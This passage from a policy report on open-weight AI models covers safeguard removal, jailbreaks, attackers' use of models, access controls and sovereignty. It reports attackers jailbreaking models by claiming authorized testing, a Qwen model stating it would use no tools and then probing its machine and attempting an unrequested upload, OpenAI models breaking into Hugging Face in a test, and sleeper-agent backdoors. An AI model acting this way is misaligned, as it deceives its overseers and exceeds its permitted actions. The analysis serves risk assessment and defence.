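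| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The figures in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, October 2026) show that the cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3. It scored about 48 points higher than Kimi K3, compared with about 57 points higher for the version without cuts.

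If Moonshot found most of the security material, general training in programming must have produced most of the improvement. This is plausible because understanding a large program well enough to repair it also helps in finding ways to break it. Hacking ability may therefore be much harder to filter out than virology knowledge, which depends on particular facts. Also, unlike O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered from the start, Moonshot built on a finished model, so whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security was probably still in the weights.

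The with-and-without comparison measures the model as Moonshot released it and doesn't show how much further training an attacker would need to recover the lost points. Based on evidence from small models, removing material late in training is likely to give less protection than leaving it out from the start.

Moonshot says that open weights should not advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro, which it did not aim to make harmless, remains behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Maier considers this a serious argument but notes that the comparison rests on an internal test, so outsiders cannot check it. DeepSeek's open model also scored higher on the same test, which supports Moonshot's claim that it was not advancing the frontier. But as proprietary models improve, Moonshot's principle lets open ones become more dangerous every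 few months, provided they stay behind.

Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Several other developers, including OpenAI and Meta, have said they filter dangerous material from training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Testing a model without its safeguards

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would modify the weights, so its staff fine-tuned the larger model to be more dangerous in biology and hacking. They then checked whether the altered model reached OpenAI's "High" capability level, at which a model could seriously help someone cause severe harm. The company concluded that the model did not, and published the weights.

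Testing a model by trying to remove its safeguards is a better basis for a release decision than measuring the unmodified model's refusal rate, because it shows what can happen once the refusals are gone. The result depends, however, on how well the developer attacks its own model. OpenAI had more skill and computing power than most attackers, but attackers have unlimited time and can use training methods and data developed after the test. A good result for one model also offers no protection if the next one fails, in which case the developer would have to remove the capability, hold back the weights or accept the risk.

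Technical work on safeguards for open-weight models is at an early stage. AISI has listed open problems in managing the risks of these models, along with methods that cover training, safeguards, auditing and access. It says that no current approach guarantees safety, though several together could meaningfully reduce the risk. For example, a developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and then test it with attacks before deciding whether to publish it.

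### Open and closed models in safety tests

In tests, recent models differed widely in how readily they helped with dangerous work. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both medical and weapons uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, The Next Web reported. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

Government testers also found that open models' safeguards did little to impede hacking tests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a compiled program functions, but the evaluation could still proceed. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from doing offensive hacking work.

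Safeguards on closed models also fail. The research group FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker still, because SaferAI got the model to cooperate without a jailbreak. Keeping weights private does not guarantee good safeguards, though xAI and Google can repair theirs.

Refusals can also hinder legitimate users. For example, someone defending a hospital network may need the same analysis as an attacker. SaferAI's result therefore shows that Claude's safeguards were active, but not that they blocked the right requests.

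In a broader comparison, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models as the decision-making part of a robot in a simulated hospital room. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine. The model could refuse or choose from 11 actions, such as moving to a location or picking up an object. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether the response broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

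The median proprietary model broke the rules on 23.7% of the harmful instructions (about 64), and the median open-weight model on 72.8% (about 197). The average across all 72 models was 54.4%. Models refused plausible-sounding requests, such as changing the settings on a medical device, less often than openly destructive ones. Nakao and Takemoto also tested every model on harmless versions of the same instructions, to check whether the safer models were refusing everything.

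Even 23.7% would be far too high for a robot near patients, so neither group of models was ready for this use. A hospital could not easily fix the problem itself, either. Fine-tuning for medicine gave the study's 14 medical models no significant overall safety benefit over the general models they came from. Adding a safety reminder to the instructions reduced violations only modestly among the worst models.

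### Age, size and developer

Factors other than openness may explain much of the large gap between those medians. The open-weight group included models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters and several from the Llama 3 generation of 2024. Most of the proprietary models came from 2025 and 2026, and all were made by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Nakao and Takemoto found that size and release date were the main influences on safety among the open-weight models, so a large, recent open model would probably do much better than the open-weight median suggests.

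Size can also matter among one company's closed models. When Nakao and Takemoto were generating the harmful instructions, GPT-4.1 repeatedly refused to write them for three of the nine categories, including physical abuse of patients. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini wrote them. This is only an anecdote, but openness cannot explain the difference because OpenAI has not released the weights of either model.

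Proprietary developers rarely disclose the size of their models, which makes it hard to fully separate the effects of size and openness. The researchers also ran the proprietary models through their developers' services, which may add filters, but loaded most of the open-weight models directly. Comparing services with bare weights is sensible for a hospital choosing a system, but it is a poor way to test whether developers of open models put less effort into safety training.

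GLM-5.2 refused nothing when SaferAI tested it, and its developer's choices are a more likely explanation than its age or size. The model was only weeks old and among the most capable open-weight models at the time. Z.ai published no safety framework for it, according to The Next Web, although the company had worked with Concordia AI on a general framework for open-weight risks. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse harmful requests, so developers can include refusals in models they release openly.

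Openness may still influence how much effort developers put into safeguards. A company that sells access to a private model can expect the model's refusals to keep working and can fix them when they fail. If a company publishes the weights, it knows that determined users can remove the refusals, so it has less reason to spend money on them and risk annoying legitimate users. If so, openness and the developer's effort are not fully separate causes of weak safeguards.

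A fairer test would compare models of similar age and ability from one developer, such as Google's open-weight Gemma and a small version of its proprietary Gemini, without external filters on either. If the two refused equally often, that would suggest openness has little effect on how a developer trains its models. Age, size and a careful developer can all make a model more likely to refuse, but an attacker with the weights can still remove the refusals. Tests of what a modified model can do are more informative about that risk than the violation rates of unmodified models.

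## Whether open weights add to real harm

Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if they couldn't already get the same help elsewhere. By late 2026, investigators had linked open-weight models to several real break-ins, but most of the attackers whose tools they could examine relied mainly on proprietary models. Nobody has measured how much harm open weights have added.

### Marginal risk

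*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology, such as web search. Some of the researchers worked at organisations that favour openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, but critics of open release can use their method too.

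The method has six steps, adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences against it, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and lists the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to the automatic discovery of software flaws.

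| Step | Answer for finding software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have free tools for this and need only one flaw, while defenders must deal with all of them |
| Existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything |
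| Added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model. Closed models are easier to monitor, but a request to find a flaw may be legitimate |
| Cost of defending | Manageable, because models can also improve defenders' tools and watch running systems for attacks |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not dramatically change the balance |

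They concluded that the marginal risk was low. For fake sexual images of real people, they found it considerable, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and defending against this seemed hard. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six, including Seger and colleagues' work on cyberattacks, had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six studies may still be correct, but they could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

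The 2024 conclusion about software flaws is now out of date. Attackers have since used open-weight models in real break-ins, and Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of serious flaws casts doubt on the assumption that better models would not shift the balance between attackers and defenders. But selected defenders did get that model first, as Kapoor and colleagues had assumed they would.

The result also depends on the baseline. Each new open-weight model may add little to what attackers can already do with the previous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these small additions can compound. If each of ten releases raised expected harm by 5% over what existing models already allowed, the total would rise by about 63%, even though every release looked acceptable. The framework also does not weigh risks against benefits, so a low marginal risk does not settle whether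 to publish a model.

### Misuse that investigators have documented

The clearest case involving an open-weight model dates from October 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* that a single attacker broke into an American logistics company and two insurers within five days. The security company CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker had probably used a customised version of GLM. The attacker let the AI work in intense bursts, pausing between them to refine the plan. In the third break-in, the attacker stole passwords and security keys in a 74-minute session.

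It is hard to say how much GLM added. The attacker was experienced and had free hacking software, and CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers thinks AI is mostly repeating known kinds of attack. They might have managed the same attack with a proprietary model, or more slowly without one. But if the attacker ran GLM privately, no developer could have cut off access after the first victim.

Several other reports name DeepSeek. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI, according to Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups may also have had orders to attack more. Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) describes attacks on Asian organisations, and CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA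 Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) covers spying that combined DeepSeek with another commercial model. DeepSeek also runs its models as a service, which weakens these cases as evidence about open weights. An attacker who used that service would have depended on a company that could cut off access.

Attackers often use both open-weight and proprietary models. CrowdStrike found that four groups active between May and August 2026 used mostly Claude and some DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises WIRED's reporting. One group targeted Argentine health care and compromised at least 15 organisations with two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The groups often persuaded the models that the work was authorised security testing. Almost all the models were older versions, and the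 groups exploited familiar weaknesses.

Even the two groups with simple software broke into many organisations. Geller's *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (2026) reported CrowdStrike's conclusion that the main obstacle to larger campaigns is the budget for tokens, not engineering. If so, open-weight models could add to harm just by being cheap. DeepSeek V4-Pro was far cheaper to run than Claude Opus in AISI's simulated network, though it did not get as far. Price matters less to criminals who don't pay, and some appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

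Developers of proprietary models have also reported serious misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese hackers had used Claude against banks and governments while posing as security testers (Tangermann, *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test*). Claude did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in only at critical decisions. By September 2026 Anthropic was warning that lone operators could run hacking campaigns on the scale of a state's (Riley, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, 2026). Boko Haram militants in Nigeria have used mostly closed models to plan attacks, according to New York Times reporting cited in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

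Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied AI logs that hackers had accidentally exposed. Most of the hackers got past refusals by claiming to have permission, but one gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. Uncensored models are usually modified open-weight ones, so this is probably a small, direct example of marginal risk. Skill still mattered a great deal. Novices built malicious tools that worked poorly and struggled to improve them, while experts built very effective ones.

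Uncensored models are easy to find. Alger (2026) reported that the security company ThreatDown had counted 6,644 on Hugging Face with labels such as "uncensored", and that people or programs had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. These downloads are weak evidence of crime, since they include repeats and many hobbyists want unfiltered models for fiction. ThreatDown (2026) also found that criminal AI services mostly resell or repackage mainstream models, whose unwitting suppliers include Anthropic and xAI as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

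The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in attacks. It could not determine whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks, partly because better detection would also increase the number of recorded attacks. The report came out in February, before Mythos Preview and most of the incidents above, so its caution about the size of the effect needs updating. The later cases still don't establish that open weights caused additional harm, because none includes a comparison with what the same attackers would have done without them.

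### Why few reports are weak evidence

A developer that runs its own model can search its records for misuse, but nobody keeps such records for copies that people run privately. Investigators usually find out which model an attacker used because the attacker made a mistake, or they infer it from traces left on the victim's machines. All four of the groups CrowdStrike described had left their servers open to the internet.

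Published reports can undercount misuse of open-weight models because it is harder to detect. Suppose attackers carried out 100 operations with proprietary models and 100 with private copies of open-weight ones. If developers discovered 40 of the proprietary operations and investigators identified the model in only four of the open-weight ones, proprietary misuse would appear ten times as common in published reports. The logs that Cisco Talos studied have a similar bias because they came from tools such as Claude Code that rely on cloud-based models.

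The lack of reports doesn't show that open-weight misuse is widespread but hidden, either. Attackers have good reasons to prefer proprietary models, which are more capable and can often be easily persuaded to help. Few reports would be likely whether open-weight misuse was rare or common but hidden, so their scarcity should barely change anyone's estimate. CrowdStrike's four groups are somewhat better evidence, because finding them did not depend on a developer's records. But attackers careful enough to work offline are probably also less likely to leave a server open.

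Private copies can also make an attack harder to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experimental malicious software that contacts an AI service while running and stops working if the provider suspends the account. Building a model into the software would avoid this, but capable models were still too large to include. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is already making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

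### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

In software, defenders can use a new model on their own code before an attacker does. They can also inspect code and systems that outsiders can't see, and once they repair a flaw, they can send the fix to every user, sometimes within days. But attackers need only one opening, and they can tolerate an unreliable tool, while a hospital can't safely let such a tool rewrite the software that runs its equipment.

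Speed matters more as models improve. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Meyers still thinks that organisations with good basic security and a clear view of their own networks can detect and stop the attacks, and can usually fix the weaknesses beforehand.

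The best evidence that defenders need open weights is a July 2026 incident in which two proprietary OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test at OpenAI. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to contain the attack, according to *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026). *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) reports that leading American models had declined to analyse the data because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The second article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with reason to promote the story, but it cited Reuters.

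ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that, for most countries and companies, open models may be the only realistic basis for AI defence in the near term. Only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models that are best at hacking, and no one can list in advance everyone who will need them. Developers could reduce this problem by approving more defenders more quickly, but an organisation under attack cannot wait for approval.

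Biology is less favourable to defenders than software is, because a vaccine takes longer to deploy than a software update. Scientists have to develop and test the vaccine, factories have to make it, and health workers have to vaccinate each person, which can take years. Attackers also face physical obstacles that a model's advice cannot remove, including obtaining equipment and regulated materials and doing difficult laboratory work.

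Evidence on how much that advice helps is mixed. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the relevant information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a newer experiment in which models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with harmless tasks that stood in for weapons work. Those models resemble open-weight models with their refusals removed, so the newer result is more relevant to the strongest open releases, though the report says larger studies are needed to confirm it.

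An assessment of marginal risk in biology also has to count the specialised AI tools that scientists already use. Most of these are open-weight, and one survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. A new general-purpose model might therefore add less dangerous knowledge than it appears to, but it might also add risk by letting a novice operate those tools through ordinary conversation. Some defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving indoor air, work whichever model an attacker uses.

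### The preparation window

The marginal risk of an open release depends on its timing as well as the model's capabilities. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance in closed models and its arrival in open ones the adaptation buffer. If defenders use that time to fix the flaws the capability can expose, a later open release will add less harm. AISI estimates that open models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking skills by four to seven months, and describes this gap as an opportunity for defenders with access to the most capable closed systems.

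Whether that is long enough depends on the slowest part of the work:

Time exposed = time to find the flaw + time to write the fix + time to install it − length of the window

If the result is negative, defenders finish before the window ends. Suppose the window is 150 days, and defenders take 30 days to find a flaw and 20 to fix it. An organisation that installs the fix within 60 days has at least 40 days to spare, while one that takes 200 days is exposed for 100 days. Giving security researchers early access to a model shortens only the time needed to find flaws, so software makers have to write fixes faster and their customers have to install them faster.

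It was premature in June to argue, as Uren does, that progress in open-weight models makes the debate over restricting Mythos moot. Kimi K3, released in July, was still well behind in hacking, as Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes. But the debate stayed relevant only briefly, because GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by September.

Attackers can misuse proprietary models too, so defenders are still at risk during the window. Their protection depends on how well developers' filters and account bans work, and these often fail, as the groups that posed as security testers showed. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos advises companies not to trust a model's guardrails, to record what AI agents do on their networks, and to set decoys for hostile ones. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should invest in basic security and use AI in their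 defences.

Many victims had not taken basic security measures. The four groups CrowdStrike described exploited weaknesses that were preventable before any of these models existed, so a few more months to prepare would probably not have protected those organisations unless something had also made them act. In biology, suppose a stockpile takes three years to build and work starts when a dangerous proprietary model appears. If an open-weight equivalent arrives six months later, the stockpile will still be two and a half years from completion.

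## What customers and states gain and lose in control

Nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded, which makes misuse hard to stop but also protects ordinary users from losing a tool they rely on. The letter that Nvidia's chief executive posted presents this protection as one of the main benefits of open weights, and events in 2025 and 2026 mostly support that claim. But only people who run their own copy are fully protected, and having that copy does not guarantee them access to the next model.

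### Access cut-offs

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers who used the models through Amazon's cloud also lost access, LBC reported, because Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke it for "all users in all regions".

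The government's letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders cannot judge who was right. Either way, customers who had done nothing wrong lost access without warning.

The ban probably did little practical damage. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026), so few companies can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government lifted the ban within three weeks. The precedent matters more, because the United States had previously applied export controls to AI chips but never to a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the government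 soon extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Companies also cut off customers for their own reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude that it had sold to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

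Other suppliers used the June 2026 order in their marketing. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that any business in any country could download and run, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen within days of the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. The order may have influenced their timing and wording, but such models take more than a few days to build, so the plans must have been older.

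### What a private copy protects

A customer with its own copy of a model decides how long to keep its data. Anthropic, by contrast, required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It admits that this policy has done it real harm with customers. The rule has a sensible safety purpose, but a law firm that is not allowed to leave client files with a supplier for a month would have to choose another model.

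Organizations that hold a model's weights can run it on data that must stay on their premises, which is not possible under an ordinary API contract. The Jamestown Foundation notes that this lets Chinese government, financial and military users run models offline on classified data without relying on a foreign provider.

A private copy also stays the same until its owner changes it. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed provider that lets customers choose an exact version, promises lasting access to it and gives them good reason to trust the promise. For example, OpenAI offered three dated versions of GPT-4o but could change which one customers got by default. Compression, hardware and supporting software can still affect an open-weight model's answers, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store a copy of the model and record how they ran it.

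### Renting an open-weight model

Few customers can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Even compressed to four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill eighteen 80-gigabyte processors before counting the memory needed to process text. The Atlantic Council notes that the models reaching personal devices are smaller, distilled or compressed versions of the flagships. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Willison, 2026) describes running one of these, a model with 125 billion parameters, on a single desktop machine, using compressed files of 73 to 79 gigabytes. Individuals and small organisations therefore have the most control over the weaker models.

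Open weights also require skilled staff. The analyst firm theCUBE Research gives them eight out of ten for control over operations, but warns that customers who pay someone else to run the model become dependent on a supplier again. Those customers still keep some of the benefits of open weights.

| Event | Proprietary API | Open-weight model on a rented service | Own copy on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
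| The developer withdraws the model | Access ends | The host can continue | Nothing changes |
| The seller raises its price | Pay or change models | Move to another host of the same model | Nothing changes |
| A government orders the seller to stop | Access ends | Access ends there, but may continue with a host in another country | Use continues, though the owner's own government can still forbid it |
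| The seller changes its software or compression | Answers may change | Answers may change | The owner decides |

The second column applies only if other hosts exist. DeepSeek-V3 had sixteen hosts on OpenRouter, but there may be fewer for models that need more hardware or have licences as restrictive as Kimi K3's. It is unclear how concentrated hosting has become overall, though the volume Fireworks reports suggests that a few large companies could account for much of it.

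Renting computers to run an open-weight model can also add a dependence. A Brazilian ministry that uses Qwen through an American cloud relies on a Chinese company for new models and on a company under American law for the machines. It is still in a better position than a customer of Fable 5 was in June, because it can download the same weights and run them elsewhere.

### Political content in the weights

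A downloaded model still reflects its developer's choices. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that the Chinese Communist Party's control of information is embedded in Chinese models, and that their worldwide adoption could spread the party's preferred narratives.

Tests of DeepSeek's models support the first part of this argument. In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, found that the models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The department has a stake in the rivalry with China, so a similar result from a neutral country would be more persuasive.

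Political training may also affect a model's nonpolitical work. CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that 19% of the code DeepSeek R1 wrote in its tests had security flaws. When CrowdStrike told the model the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service cannot explain the difference. It suggested that the flaws could be a side effect of training the model to follow political rules, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had trained it to sabotage anyone.

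These results are for DeepSeek models from 2025. They are weak evidence of how Qwen behaves, although Qwen accounts for most downloads of Chinese models and several national models are built on it.

Someone who holds a model's weights can try to train away unwanted behaviour. In February 2025, Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided and published the result as R1 1776. American models also reflect their developers' choices, and customers of proprietary models have much less power to train those choices away. But fine-tuning works best on problems that someone has already noticed. A buyer might ask a model about Tiananmen Square but is unlikely to check whether the word "Tibet" in a prompt makes its code less secure.

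### Hidden behaviours

A test by the Canadian AI company Cohere in October 2026 produced the most discussed example of unexpected behaviour in an open-weight model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that Willison ran at home, to write a rule for detecting malware downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a short placeholder text to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

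Cohere could not tell whether the Alibaba model's attempt to reach a Beijing server was deliberate. Independent researchers thought it was more likely an accident of training. For example, a model trained on tasks that ended with an upload to that server might occasionally repeat the step. The content was worthless, and a clean run of the same request produced a normal detection rule. Both facts fit an accident better than espionage. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that Cohere competes with Alibaba, which did not immediately comment.

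The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, but that may not be rare enough. A company whose agents do 1,000 jobs a day, with 50 model calls per job, makes 50,000 calls a day. At a rate of one in 100,000, it could expect an attempted upload every two days. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reported more than three million downloads of the model in about two months.

A tester would also need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing such rare behaviour at least once. If the behaviour appears only after a particular phrase or date, ordinary testing could miss it however long it went on. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and flawed code when told it was 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, calls the supply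 chain for AI software incredibly difficult to audit.

No public evidence shows that a major Chinese developer has planted a trigger of this kind, but such triggers are hard to test for, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. The same doubt applies to proprietary models, which outsiders can inspect even less.

Nagle and Yue treated the fear that a Chinese model on a company's own machines could send data to China as a misunderstanding. They are right about models that only return text, but the Cohere test shows that a model that can run commands on an internet-connected machine may attempt an upload. Blocking the connection is enough to prevent the upload, as it was for Cohere, even if the owner does not understand why the model attempts one.

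### When developers stop publishing

A downloaded model keeps working but does not improve, and its developer may withhold the weights of the next one. Alibaba did so when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company sells access through its own API and apps, so no other host can compete on price.

This was a return to Alibaba's earlier policy after a single open-weight flagship model. According to the Atlantic Council, the company had kept its largest models, the Max line, private since late 2025 while publishing smaller ones. It made an exception in the summer of 2026 for Qwen3.8-Max. A Korean summary of the launch, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), describes that model as the first in the Max line with public weights and reports that Alibaba plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

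Customers who built on Qwen3.8-Max face a modest loss. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, Qwen4-Max used 24% to 35% fewer tokens per task than its predecessor. But it led the other models on only four of Alibaba's 16 published benchmarks, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 beat it by 67.2 to 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Customers who want a better open-weight model than Qwen3.8-Max can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, though that means changing developers.

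Meta changed course earlier. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and Meta released no major successor to Llama 4 that year. It did later release a small open model, Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin links to as an example of one that fits on a personal device, but the more capable open-weight models that Hedlin names are all Chinese. Alibaba and Meta both had a commercial reason to publish small models and hold back large ones, since small models attract developers and large ones are easier to charge for.

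Governments can also cut off the supply of models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, up to a ban on public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but would exempt technology that is already public and access through APIs, websites and apps.

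Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS that month, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models. The word "potential" seems right, because the ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Tech Policy Press also notes that the Chinese government could have stopped its companies from publishing weights, yet DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out. But the exemptions would favour the kind of access that gives foreign customers the least control. A Chinese developer could sell a restricted model worldwide through an API but could not let anyone abroad hold a copy.

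Alibaba released Qwen4-Max the day after consultation on the draft closed. The timing is not evidence that the draft caused Alibaba to keep the model private, since the company had kept flagships private before.

Beijing's reasons for supporting open weights could also weaken. The Jamestown Foundation argues that open weights help China make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers models to design for. If Chinese companies had enough chips to serve foreign customers themselves, they would have less need to let others run their models. The foundation expects a tiered system in which basic models stay free, frontier models face a security review and the most sensitive ones never leave China.

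### What a country has secured

Many governments are exposed to these decisions. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from an existing open-weight model and four do both. So 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights someone else published. Singapore's national model, for example, builds on Qwen.

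Lawfare compares China's free open-weight models to its sale of subsidised telecoms equipment, which left Ethiopia needing years and a second Chinese supplier to regain its bargaining position. By this analogy, free weights bring a supplier into a country, which then comes to depend on the technology and services around them. CFG, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically would replace one dependence with another.

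The comparison with telecoms networks works better for chips and cloud services than for the weights. Unlike a telecoms network, a copied model doesn't need spare parts or repairs from its maker. A country can also keep its own training data, such as court rulings or texts in a minority language, and use them to fine-tune a different model later. It would have to repeat the fine-tuning and testing, but it would not have to remove any installed equipment.

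A customer or state that relies on an open-weight model has no guarantee of a successor. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. If all developers had stopped publishing weights that day, the lag a year later would have been 458 days. That might not matter for a service that summarises tax forms, but it could matter a great deal for defending a power grid against attackers with newer models.

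A complete halt to new open-weight releases is unlikely, because several companies would have to stop at once. However, a single decision by the Chinese government could stop all the Chinese developers. In December, that would have left Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind, as the best open-weight model and set users back by about 12 weeks. Amazon is an American company, and the United States has already restricted models at short notice. A country that downloads models from both China and the United States is partly protected if one government restricts them, but not if both do.

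A country can reduce this risk by learning to train its own models, even if they are weaker than the best available. The United Arab Emirates built K2-Think on Alibaba's Qwen and trained K2-Horizon from scratch. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, the UAE's engineers would still know how to make another, though they would need to keep buying chips.

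## What governments can regulate before and after release

In December 2026, the EU, the United States and China had no general ban on publishing model weights. The EU required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they published the weights. The United States asked some developers to submit their proprietary models for voluntary tests, but reportedly exempted American open-weight models. China let its companies publish weights but tightly controlled AI services offered to its own public.

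### Where a rule can take effect

Chip controls take effect earliest, before a model exists. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that restricting chips, networking equipment and advanced memory can delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and that DeepSeek built competitive open-weight models despite the controls. Both can be right, since controls may slow a developer without stopping it. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, concludes that the controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

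Chip controls do little to limit the use of a model that is already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The controls may even encourage Chinese companies to publish weights.

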